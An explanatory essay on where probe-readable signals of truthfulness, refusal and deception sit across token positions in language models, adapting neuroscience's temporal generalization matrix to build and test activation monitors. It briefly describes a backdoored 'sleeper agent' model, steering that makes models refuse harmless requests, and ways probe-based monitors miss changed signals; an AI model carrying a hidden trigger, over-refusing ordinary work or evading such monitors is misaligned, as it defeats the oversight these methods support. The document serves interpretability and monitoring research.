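# Where signals of truthfulness, refusal and deception appear and persist across the tokens of a language model

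## What does it mean to read a signal at one token?

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers for each token it reads or writes. Researchers have found information in these numbers that matters for safety: whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful, whether the model is about to refuse, and whether a reply is deceptive. A small classifier can often detect these properties from the numbers, and adding the right vector to the numbers can change what the model does. Both operations happen at particular tokens, and a classifier that works at one token may fail a few tokens later. A claim that a model "represents" harmfulness or deceit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies at which tokens.

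### From a chat to a row of tokens

A tokenizer cuts the text into pieces called tokens. According to Mistral AI's developer guide *Tokenization*, a token can be a single character, part of a word or a symbol, and each has an ID number in the model's vocabulary. The model then takes the sequence of IDs, predicts the next one, appends it and repeats.

The chat template, not this loop, separates the user from the assistant. It is a fixed pattern of control tokens that marks where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. The pattern varies between models, though some families share one. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, for example, share a base model but use different markers, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation. The template usually also ends the prompt with a few tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead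 of answering it.

Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation illustrates its format with the question "What is the capital of France?". Without the system message, which is optional according to Meta's *Llama 3* page, and with a plausible reply added, the exchange is 25 tokens long.

| Position | Token | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker for the start of the text | |
| 2–5 | marker that opens a header; "user"; marker that closes the header; blank line | |
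| 6–11 | What / is / the / capital / of / France | |
| 12 | ? | last instruction token |
| 13–17 | end-of-turn marker; marker that opens a header; "assistant"; marker that closes the header; blank line | post-instruction tokens |
| 18 | The | first reply token |
| 19–22 | capital / of / France / is | |
| 23 | Paris | answer token |
| 24 | . | last token of the reply |
| 25 | end-of-turn marker | |

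"Last token" is a treacherous phrase in this literature. In work on prompts it usually means position 17, the last thing the model reads before it starts to write. In work on finished replies it means position 24 or 25. (The model stops once it has produced the end-of-turn marker, so position 25 only gets numbers of its own if someone runs the finished text through the model again.)

### How the numbers at one position build up

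The model turns each token ID into a vector and passes the whole row of vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe each layer as adding to a running total, the residual stream. With h(ℓ, t) for the total at layer ℓ and token position t, and leaving out some rescaling steps:

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + attention(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t)

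The attention term brings in information from other positions as a weighted sum, with weights the model computes for each text. The MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms what is already at position t. The vector h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. Llama-3.3-70B, one of Meta's larger open models, has 80 layers, so our one-line exchange has about 2,000 activations, and a researcher could read any of them. Each activation holds 8,192 numbers, the size that *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a study of deception probes, gives for its raw-activation probe.

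Attention at position t draws only on positions 1 to t (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). The activation at the question mark that ends a user's question is therefore the same whether the reply turns out true or false.

The rule also explains why so many researchers read the post-instruction tokens. These tokens are identical in every single-turn chat with a given model, so if the activations at position 17 differ between two prompts, the difference must have come from earlier in the text, through attention.

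It is also easy to read a signal one token too late. The model computes each new token from the activation at the position before it, so the activation at position 17 produces "The", and the activation at "is" produces "Paris". A researcher who reads at "Paris" is reading after the model has produced the answer and taken it back in as input. The state that led to the answer is one token earlier, at "is".

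### Probes, directions and steering

A linear probe turns an activation into a single number:

score = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as the activation, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 that can be treated as a probability. To train the probe, researchers collect labeled texts, run the model over them, and save the activation at one chosen layer and position from each text. They then adjust w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,193 adjustable numbers, and with a few hundred training texts it can generally fit any labels, even random ones, so only its performance on texts outside the training set is informative.

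The usual measure of that performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The deceptive reply scores higher in five of the six possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the negative example higher more often than not. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it can make monitors look a little better than they are, because a monitor has to raise an alarm at some fixed score. Balanced accuracy, the mean of a probe's accuracy on deceptive and on honest examples, does depend on a threshold, and guessing again gives 0.5. In *The Geometry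 of Lies*, one probe averaged an AUROC of 0.778 across the evaluation sets but a balanced accuracy of only 0.626.

The weight vector w also defines a direction in activation space along which the property varies. Subtracting one mean activation from another is a simpler way to find such a direction. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the mean over 128 harmless instructions from the mean over 128 harmful ones and used the difference as the direction.

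Many directions in a model's activations may carry the signal for a single property. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for deceptive arguments, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. They found about 20 such directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Their probes were near chance in the early layers, did best in the middle ones and declined slightly after that.

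Steering uses a direction to change behaviour. While the model runs, researchers replace an activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength of the push; a negative α pushes the other way. When Arditi and colleagues added their direction to the activations of harmless prompts, the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The opposite operation, ablation, deletes whatever part of h lies along v: for a v of length 1, h′ = h − (v · h)v.

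### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a probe at position 17 separates the requests a model will refuse from those it will answer, with an AUROC of 0.95. The score directly shows only that a probe can read the signal at that position. Saying that the model "represents refusal" there can mean just this, but it can also mean that the same direction carries the signal at other positions, that the model uses the signal at position 17, or that the signal predicts the reply rather than describing the request. People often treat these claims as the same.

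Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, points out that probes extract a good deal of information even from randomized versions of a model, so an accuracy of, say, 87.8% means little without a baseline. One remedy is a control task, in which researchers give the same inputs random labels, train a second probe on those, and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that how to extend them to whole sentences is less clear. This is a problem here, because truthfulness and deception are properties of whole statements.

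A probe may also succeed by reading something other than the intended signal. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that mostly identifies the word itself. Similarly, a refusal probe on the reply token at position 18 may have learned only that refusals begin with "I" or "Sorry". The words at positions 13 to 17 never change, so a probe there can't use this shortcut, although it can still rely on the topic of the request. A poor score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a linear probe misses.

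To show that the same direction carries the signal elsewhere, a researcher has to freeze the probe from position 17, apply it at position 18, 23 or 24, and compare it with a new probe trained at that position. If both do well, the signal is still in a form the old probe can detect. If only the new one does, the signal is present in a different form, and a monitor built on the old probe would miss it. Neuroscientists make this comparison for every pair of moments in a table called the temporal generalization matrix. Comparing the two probes' weight vectors directly is a weaker test, because where dozens of directions carry a signal, as Boxo and colleagues found, two probes can point in different directions and both still work.

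Whether the model *uses* the signal is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention. One can ablate the direction and see whether behaviour changes, or copy the component along it from one prompt's activation into another's and see whether the model then behaves as it did on the first prompt. Belinkov reports that Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could read well and found that the model's predictions did not necessarily get much worse. Neither kind of test is conclusive. Barez and colleagues warn that an ablation may have no effect because the model holds redundant copies of the information, and that steering can succeed through pathways the model does not normally rely on.

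Showing that a signal matters "here" also requires intervening only at the position in question. Arditi and colleagues took each direction from a single position, but they added it at all positions and ablated it at all positions and all layers. Their result is strong evidence that the direction matters for refusal, but it doesn't show at which tokens it matters.

The signal could still describe the request or predict the reply. Models refuse most harmful requests, so a probe that detects only harm in the request will also appear to predict refusal well. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations tended to group by whether the instruction was harmful at the last instruction token, and by whether the model went on to refuse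 at the last post-instruction token. This suggests that the activations describe the request at the first position and predict the reply at the second, only a few tokens later.

Activations carry information about text the model has not yet produced. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used single activations from GPT-J-6B, an early open model, to predict the tokens it would produce two or more places later. At some layers, the predictions were more than 48% accurate. But chat models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt, with the same activations over it, can lead to a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. A probe at position 17 can therefore at best estimate how likely a refusal is.

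### A place to read and a place to push

Someone who builds a monitor may need only the first of these claims. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. MacDiarmid's team built a direction from short yes-or-no exchanges about whether the model was doing something dangerous. They read it at the final token of each input and picked out the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. For monitoring, it did not matter whether the model used that direction.

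The builder of a monitor has to choose which position to read. A monitor at position 12 or 17 runs before the model has written a word, so it can block the reply entirely, but it can't use anything in the reply. A monitor at position 23 can use the answer, but by then the user may have seen it. A long reply has thousands of positions, and the builder has to pick one or combine the scores from many, which is called pooling.

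Steering also requires choosing a token position. A vector added at position t changes the activation there and, through attention in higher layers, can change activations at every later position, but not at earlier ones. Steering during the prompt can therefore alter how the model processes the request, while steering that starts at position 18 affects only the reply.

Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction by testing how well candidates from each post-instruction token and layer suppressed or induced refusal. Llama-3 8B has five such tokens and 32 layers, which makes 160 candidates. The best direction came from the last token of the prompt in nine of their thirteen models. In both Llama-3 models it came from the end-of-turn marker, four tokens earlier.

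## How do neuroscientists tell a lasting code from a changing one?

The comparison between frozen and refitted probes comes from neuroscience, where it is made across moments in time instead of token positions. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic field around a person's head with some 300 sensors, hundreds of times a second. Electroencephalography (EEG) similarly measures voltages on the scalp. Each instant yields a list of numbers, and a linear probe (neuroscientists say "classifier" or "decoder") can often read from it what the person has just seen or heard, sometimes for a second or more. During that time, the brain might hold the information in one pattern of activity or move it through a series of different patterns. A curve of decoding performance over time can look the same in both cases. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*,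 proposed a systematic way to distinguish them, called temporal generalization.

### Filling in the matrix

Researchers take sensor readings over many repetitions, or trials, of a short event and align the trials at the moment of the stimulus. For each time t, they train a classifier w(t) on the readings from that time alone to separate two conditions, such as an expected and an unexpected sound. They then apply w(t), without retraining it, to readings from held-out trials at every time t′, and write each score in row t, column t′. These scores form the temporal generalization matrix.

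Each diagonal cell shows ordinary decoding, with a classifier trained and tested at the same moment. Each row shows how one frozen classifier performs over time, and the diagonal cell in the same column shows how a refitted classifier performs on the same data. Before inferring a changing code, Frisby, Halai and colleagues (2026), in *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation*, check that the classifier from time A works at A but not at B, and that the one from B works at B but not at A.

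King and Dehaene score the cells with AUROC because accuracy depends on a threshold, which, like the classifier's direction, is learned at the training time. Suppose two conditions average +1 and −1 along that direction, with noise of standard deviation 1. A threshold at zero sorts 84% of trials correctly, and the AUROC is 0.92. If every reading then drifts upward by 3, the averages become 4 and 2, nearly all trials land above zero, and accuracy drops to about 51%. The AUROC is still 0.92 because the two conditions are as far apart as before.

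The off-diagonal cells also need held-out trials, even though they test the classifier at a different time, because noise in brain recordings changes slowly. A classifier that has overfit to noise in its training trials at 100 milliseconds (ms) may still classify those trials correctly at 120 ms, when the noise is similar, and so appear to generalize when there is no information to decode. King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014), in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, therefore kept every trial used for training at one time out of the tests at all other times.

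### Four moments worked through

A small example shows what the cells mean. Let each reading consist of two numbers. At time t the two classes lie at +u(t) and −u(t), with independent noise of standard deviation 1 on each number, and u takes these values:

- time 1: (1, 0)
- time 2: (0, 1)
- time 3: (0, 1)
- time 4: (−1, 0)

With plenty of data, the classifier trained at t learns the direction u(t). If θ is the angle between u(t) and u(t′), its scores at t′ average +cos θ for one class and −cos θ for the other. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one then has mean 2 cos θ and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

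AUROC = Φ(√2 cos θ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The full matrix is:

| Trained at | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The diagonal is 0.92 throughout, just as it would be if u had never moved. Times 2 and 3 share a stable code, so their classifiers are interchangeable. The score between times 1 and 2 is 0.50 because the information has moved to a perpendicular direction, though it is just as strong at time 2. The score between times 1 and 4 is 0.08 because the classifier from time 1 ranks the classes backwards at time 4, and reversing the sign of its score would bring it back to 0.92. Reporting only that the classifier from time 1 failed at times 2 and 4 would hide this difference.

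Even a single classifier trained on data from all four times would perform at chance at times 1 and 4, because those two times cancel and it would learn (0, 1).

A turn of 45° lowers the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.84. If the classes at the test time are three times as far apart, the formula becomes Φ(3√2 cos θ), and even a turn of 60° leaves an AUROC of 0.98. A high off-diagonal score therefore means that the old direction still picks up enough of the signal to rank the examples, which may be all a monitor needs, but the direction itself may have changed.

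### Seven simulated patterns

King and Dehaene simulated seven kinds of brain activity to see what matrix each one produces.

| Pattern | Simulated activity | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Three sources, active at three separate times | Three separate patches on the diagonal |
| Sustained | One source stays active | A square |
| Chain | A series of sources, each briefly active | A narrow band along the diagonal |
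| Reactivated | An earlier source becomes active again | Extra patches off the diagonal |
| Oscillating or reversing | A source changes sign | Patches below 0.5 |
| Ramping | One source slowly grows stronger | A slightly lopsided shape |
| Jittered | The onset varies from trial to trial | Edges blurred in both directions |

The sustained, chain and reactivated patterns look identical on the diagonal. Only the rest of the matrix separates them.

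Real matrices often mix these patterns. In *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, Hebart, Bankson and colleagues (2018) told 17 people which of four tasks to do, waited two seconds, and then showed the object to judge. Classifiers for the task generalized widely within the waiting period and within the object period but much less between them, which gave two blocks. However, classifiers trained in the last half second of the wait also worked through most of the object period, while those trained earlier worked only for about the first 200 ms after the object appeared. Hebart and colleagues infer that people formed an abstract version of the task rule late in the wait and then applied it to the object.

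### Two responses to an odd sound

The experiment by King, Gramfort and colleagues produced both a diagonal and a square pattern from the same people on the same trials. Nine volunteers listened to sequences of five sounds while MEG recorded their brain activity. The fifth sound either matched the first four or differed from them. In each block of trials, one of these two sequences was played 80% of the time. In half the blocks, the common sequence was the one with the different last sound, so five identical sounds were rare. This let the researchers separate local novelty (the last sound differs from the four before it) from global novelty (the whole sequence is rare).

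The local novelty gave a diagonal. Fresh classifiers could detect it for about 400 ms, but each one generalized for only about 100 ms. Some classifiers also reversed. One trained 114 ms after the fifth sound had an AUROC of 0.707 at that moment but fell below chance, to 0.343, at 200 ms. King and colleagues concluded that the pattern had only partly flipped. A simple flip would have passed through zero, dropping the diagonal to chance, but the diagonal never dropped that far. In the four-moment example, u also avoids zero, going from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) by way of (0, 1). Because of the reversal, King and colleagues treat only the period from 150 to 450 ms as a clear case of a chain.

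For the global novelty, the matrix was nearly square from about 125 ms to the end of the recording at 700 ms. Classifiers trained before 350 ms did slightly worse at other times than classifiers trained at those times, which suggests that the code shifted a little at first and then settled. King and colleagues had predicted both shapes, reasoning that a local novelty sets off an error signal that travels through a series of brain areas, while a global one engages working memory, which has to hold something steady. The sample was small, at nine people, but the contrast between the shapes doesn't depend on a subtle difference in scores. The two kinds of novelty were about equally easy to decode at their peaks (AUROCs of roughly 0.70 and 0.66).

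A code can also change quickly at first and slowly later. Frisby and colleagues describe earlier recordings from electrodes on the surface of the temporal lobe, in which classifiers could distinguish pictures of animals from pictures of objects starting at about 100 ms. Classifiers trained on early activity worked only within a narrow time window, while those trained on later activity worked within wider ones. At some electrodes, the meaning of a rise in voltage changed over time. In their own analysis of 18 patients, they found the same rapidly changing code in the power of the signal across a wide range of frequencies.

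### Keeping successive items apart

One proposal is that the brain moves information around to keep items separate, because it goes on processing each item long after the next one has arrived. King and Wyart (2021), in *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events at Each Instant*, showed people striped patches at a rate of one every 250 ms and could decode the angle of each patch from EEG for about a second. Brain activity therefore carried information about several patches at once. If they all used the same pattern, they would overlap and their order would be lost. King and Wyart found that each patch set off a wave of activity through a series of brain regions, so at any instant different regions held information about patches shown at different times.

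In speech, sounds go by faster than words and words faster than phrases, so the question of whether a code lasts or changes arises at several timescales at once. Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, recorded MEG from 21 people who listened to two hours of stories. They decoded 54 language features, grouped into six levels from speech sounds to meaning. To measure how fast a code changes, they compared how long a feature could be decoded at all with how long a single classifier could decode it. The same group had used this comparison in *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* (2022). Features of larger units generally lasted longer and changed form more slowly.

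Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *From Thought to Action*, found a similar arrangement in people producing language. They had 35 skilled typists memorize short Spanish sentences and type them without seeing the letters appear, while MEG or EEG recorded their brain activity. Information about the context became decodable first, then the word, the syllable and the letter. A key press lasted about 100 ms, but its letter was decodable for ten times as long, and up to five successive letters could be decoded from brain activity at a single instant.

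| Task | Unit | Decodable for | One classifier works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Speech sound | 0.18 s | 0.06 s |
| Listening | Word form | 0.75 s | 0.38 s |
| Listening | Word's grammatical properties | 0.54 s | 0.22 s |
| Listening | Opening and closing of phrases | 1.39 s | 0.72 s |
| Typing | Letter | 1.1 s | 0.28 s |
| Typing | Syllable | 1.4 s | 0.32 s |
| Typing | Word | 2.8 s | 0.36 s |
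| Typing | Context | 3.0 s | 0.78 s |

In listeners, a single classifier works for between a third and a half of the time that the information is present, and in typists for about a quarter or less. The two tasks aren't strictly comparable. Zhang and colleagues measured a classifier's window between the points where its score is half its peak, but they appear to have measured the decodable period up to the limits of statistical significance, which would exaggerate the gap. The table omits one exception in the listening data. For "syntactic state", which includes how deep a word sits in the structure of its sentence, single classifiers worked for longer (1.6 s) than the feature was decodable (1.25 s). Neighbouring words tend to have similar values on this feature, and Gwilliams and colleagues found in a simulation that even a brief brain response to it would look prolonged. They advise caution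 only about syntactic state.

The typing study shows most directly how the brain keeps successive items apart. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on the current letter and tested them on the letters before and after it. Each letter produced its own diagonal, parallel to the others and displaced in time. So at a given instant, a classifier for "letter pressed just now" and one for "letter pressed a moment ago" pick out different letters from the same neural activity.

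Gwilliams and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a moving code is needed. They gave successive words opposite values, +1 and −1, and had each word evoke a response lasting 293 ms, the length of an average word. When the response kept one fixed pattern and the words came at the real pace of the stories, the values cancelled and a decoder could not recover them. The decoder could recover them when two seconds of silence separated the words, or when the response moved across sensors. The simulation shows that a moving code would solve the problem, but not that the brain moves its code for that reason.

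MEG can't establish whether the code changes within a brain area or the activity moves from one area to the next. For *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used eight electrode arrays, each 3.2 mm square, to record from the brains of two patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis as they attempted to speak some 20,000 sentences. Every array showed the diagonal pattern on its own, so the code does change inside small patches of cortex. However, the codes for neighbouring items seem less cleanly separated here. A single classifier worked for about 1.0 s for phonemes and 2.5 s for words, but the phonemes lasted only about 0.3 s and the words about 0.6 s. Each window therefore spans three or four successive items, whose codes must overlap at least in part.

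The speech, typing and electrode papers all compare the moving code to the positional encodings of transformers, which mark each token's position in a sequence. None of them tests the comparison on a model.

### Other causes of the same shapes

Noise alone can make a matrix asymmetric. van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated two sets of brain scans with identical patterns and different amounts of noise. Classifiers trained on the noisier set and tested on the cleaner one did better than the reverse, by more than ten percentage points when the difference in noise was large. *Stimulus Feature-Specific Information Flow Along the Columnar Cortical Microcircuit* (2020), a study of spiking neurons, explains asymmetry in time matrices the same way. King and Dehaene, by contrast, state that for their ramping pattern, generalization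 is better from a strong signal to a weak one.

A variant of the earlier example helps to sort this out. Let the signal keep exactly the same direction but have length 0.5 at an early time and 2 at a late one, and let there be as many training trials as sensors. A classifier that uses the difference between the class averages now learns the true direction plus some random error, and the error weighs more when the signal is weak. The AUROCs come out at roughly these values:

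| Trained | Tested early | Tested late |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Late | 0.74 | 0.99 |

Training on a weak signal and testing on a strong one gives a better result (0.90) than the reverse (0.74), as van den Hurk and Op de Beeck found. But in the "tested early" column, the classifier trained on late data outperforms the one trained on the early data itself. For any fixed test data, training on a strong signal works better, which may be the truth in King and Dehaene's remark.

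The same table shows how researchers can miss a change in a code. They often call a code changed when an off-diagonal score falls below the lower of the two diagonal scores, which is 0.62 here. In this example, the direction could turn by about 75° before the early classifier's score on the late data fell that far. Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, warn that this test misses changes when the signal is stronger in one condition than in the other. They propose a tighter benchmark based on the geometric mean of the two diagonal values, but it works only for certain distance measures, not for classifier accuracy.

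Jitter makes a changing code look more stable in the matrix, which is the opposite of a clean chain's effect. Suppose that at some moment half of the trials still carry the signal along (1, 0) and the other half have already switched to (0, 1). A classifier trained at that moment learns the direction halfway between the two, and scores 0.84 both before and after the switch. The matrix then looks like a gradual transition through a shared code, although no single trial contained one. Aligning the trials well is therefore very important, and it is harder with texts of different lengths than with responses to a sound.

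Sandhaeger and Siegel describe another source of false stability. Each MEG sensor or scalp electrode picks up a blend of many neurons, and blending makes distinct patterns look alike. In their simulations, two codes used entirely separate sets of neurons, yet after blending the analysis found significant generalization between them, in the worst cases nearly every time. Failure to generalize is the safer finding, since blending can only increase the similarity. (Researchers can read every number in a language model's activations directly, so they don't have this particular problem.)

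Even a clean matrix, like a single probe, doesn't show whether the information is used. Pohl et al. (2026) call a neural response "functional" only if the brain uses it downstream. King and Dehaene point out that the primary visual area contains all the information needed to identify a face, but in a tangled form that other regions can't easily read. A powerful enough classifier could extract it anyway, so they recommend against very flexible classifiers. Linear classifiers reduce the problem but don't remove it. Gwilliams and colleagues concede that the long-lasting traces of words in their data might be a kind of resonance, still decodable after the brain has stopped using them.

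## How can the method be carried over to tokens and layers?

To apply temporal generalization to a language model, researchers replace moments with token positions and sensor readings with activations. The arithmetic stays the same, but token positions are harder to compare across examples. A point 200 ms after a sound is the same moment in every trial, while the twentieth token may be a comma in one reply and a name in another. A transformer also has layers, which add a second axis to the analysis.

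### The procedure

1. Choose a label and note the position at which it becomes true. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on a prompt set called XSTest, which includes "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". These questions are identical up to the word "a", so their activations are too, and no probe can tell them apart before the next token.
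2. Choose anchor tokens by their role, such as the last instruction token, each post-instruction token and the first twenty tokens of the reply.
3. Run the model over every conversation and save the activation at each chosen layer and anchor token.
4. Split the conversations into a training set and a test set. All tokens of a conversation go to the same side, and so do both members of a matched pair of prompts.
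5. Train a probe at each layer and position on the training conversations.
6. Freeze each probe, along with any constants that rescale its inputs, and apply it to the test conversations at every position. Each AUROC goes in the row of the training position and the column of the test position.
7. Compare each off-diagonal score with the diagonal score in its column, which comes from the probe refitted at the test position.
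8. Shuffle the labels among the conversations, repeat steps 5 and 6, and record how far the most extreme AUROC in the matrix lies from 0.5. After 1,000 shuffles, a real score is significant at the 5% level if it lies further from 0.5 than 950 of the recorded extremes.

Step 4 is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a researcher pools 5,000 tokens from 100 conversations and puts a random fifth of them in the test set. For each test token, the training set then contains about 40 tokens from the same conversation, all with the same label and similar activations, so a probe can score well by recognising the conversation. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) describes one of its own probe estimates as optimistic for this reason, because windows from one sequence could fall in both the training and test sets. The researcher can detect the mistake by shuffling the labels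 by conversation, so that tokens from the same conversation still share a label. If conversations are divided between the training and test sets, the probe will score above chance even on these meaningless labels.

Tsatsos used a stricter split. He sorted XSTest's 18 types of prompt into eight groups so that he could always test a probe on a type of wording absent from its training data. He also chose the layer using only the training groups, because picking the best of 32 layers by test score would have inflated the result.

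Step 8 uses the extremes because a matrix has many cells. With 50 positions, each layer has 2,500 cells, and if each were tested separately at the 5% level, about 125 would pass by chance.

### What the layers cost

A model with 32 layers, read at 50 positions, needs 1,600 probes. Testing every probe at every layer and position takes 1,600² = 2.56 million train-test pairs. Testing each probe only at its own layer takes 32 × 50² = 80,000 pairs, which is enough to show whether a code stays the same from token to token. Testing across layers shows whether later layers represent the signal in the same form as earlier ones.

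Testing all 2.56 million pairs on 200 conversations takes about 500 million dot products, which one GPU can compute in seconds. If the researcher saves only the anchor tokens, the activations for 1,000 conversations take up 13 gigabytes, at 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number. The permutation test takes the most compute, because 1,000 shuffles require 1.6 million more probes. Researchers can reduce this by using only a few layers or by replacing the trained probe with the difference between two mean activations.

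The number of probes also grows with the number of labels. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines models that reason in vectors instead of words, and trains a probe for each input, intermediate result and answer at every position and depth. A task with n inputs has 2n labels, n + 9 positions and four depths, which makes 560 probes when n is 5.

Saving activations at every token of long outputs is slow. For *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), generation and extraction took weeks to months, and the stored files occupy about 3 terabytes. The main cause of the delay was saving activations during generation. Running the finished text through the model afterwards, in one pass, gives the same activations apart from rounding and avoids much of the delay.

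### Lining up texts of different lengths

Many researchers count tokens back from the end of the prompt, which works within one chat template but not across several. The third token from the end is the word "assistant" in Llama 3's template but the marker that opens the model's turn in Gemma's. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) therefore recommends choosing positions with the template in mind. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) does this for Gemma and Qwen by matching the end-of-turn marker, the token that names the assistant and the final newline. Tokens in the reply can also serve as reference points. For replies that contain code, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses the first and last tokens of both the reply and the code.

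Reasoning traces have few such landmarks, so researchers often measure position as a percentage of the trace. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, reports probe scores at 75% and 100% of the reasoning. Averaging scores across traces rescaled this way can make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose a probe's score jumps from 0 to 1 in each of ten traces, at 5% of the way through the first, 15% through the second, and so on up to 95%. The average score then rises steadily, from 0.1 at 10% to 0.5 at 50% and 1 at the end.

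Plotting individual traces reveals the jumps. Researchers can also align the traces at the event itself, but they have to define the event without using the probe, for example as a particular phrase in the text or a commitment point found by resampling. If they align the traces where each probe score first crosses a threshold, the average will jump there even if the scores are pure noise.

Unequal lengths are also a problem. If refusals run to about 40 tokens and answers to about 400, the column for token 100 will contain almost no refusals, and those that remain will be unusual. The matrix should end where one class runs out, and every column should use the same conversations.

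### When the scores shift

Activations can drift from token to token, as sensor readings drift over time. This drift leaves the AUROC unchanged but can make a fixed threshold unreliable.

This happened in a transformer that Kniazev and Fijalkow trained to solve Sudoku in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026). They fitted 243 probes at the token that ends the puzzle's clues, each to detect whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box. When they applied the frozen probes to later steps of the solution, the AUROC in the middle layers stayed at about 1.0, but the share of fully correct readings fell towards zero, as it would if the code had changed. The thresholds had been learned on a sparse grid, and they no longer fitted as the grid filled up and almost every digit became present almost everywhere. The measure was also strict, because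 a reading counted as correct only if the probes were right about a digit in all 27 rows, columns and boxes.

The builder of a monitor should therefore report the AUROC, the error rate at a threshold fixed in advance, and the error rate after resetting the threshold on separate data taken from the new position.

Shifts can hurt even a monitor that has no fixed threshold if it compares scores from different positions. Suppose negative examples score −1 and positive examples score +1 at one position, and they score 2 and 4 at a later one. The AUROC is 1 at each position. Pooling the scores lowers it to 0.75, because the later negative examples (2) outrank the earlier positive ones (1).

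### Words, lengths and datasets that pose as the signal

A refusal probe that has learned only the first word of the reply, such as "Sorry", fails at the second token, where the words are different. A new probe trained there learns those words instead. The matrix then shows high accuracy only on the diagonal, which looks as if the model's representation of refusal changes from token to token, even though the probes detect only particular words.

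Reading at the post-instruction tokens avoids this, and researchers can extend the fixed stretch by giving every reply the same opening words. Another control is a text-only baseline, a simple classifier trained on the text up to the same position, without activations. Tsatsos tried baselines using counts of single words, counts of words and adjacent word pairs, counts of short character sequences, and prompt length alone. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share the same alarming words, the probes beat the best baseline by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, so in some models the probe added very little.

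Probes should be compared with a simple baseline, a text classifier that doesn't use the model under study. Harmfulness is a property of the text, so a strong enough classifier can detect it from the text alone. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* used a large text encoder as its baseline, which separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the preference probe did at the end of the user's turn. This makes the probe's success weaker evidence about the model, though it doesn't show that the model lacks the signal.

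Length and position can also predict a label. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's code would pass its tests. To control for this, the study used linear regression on the training data to predict each of the activation's 2,560 values from prompt length, then probed what the regression left unexplained. This removes only linear effects of length. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained classifiers that identified the type of reasoning step from its position alone better than chance. Activation probes outperformed them for every type of step, and the difference between types remained when the test compared only steps from similar parts of the trace.

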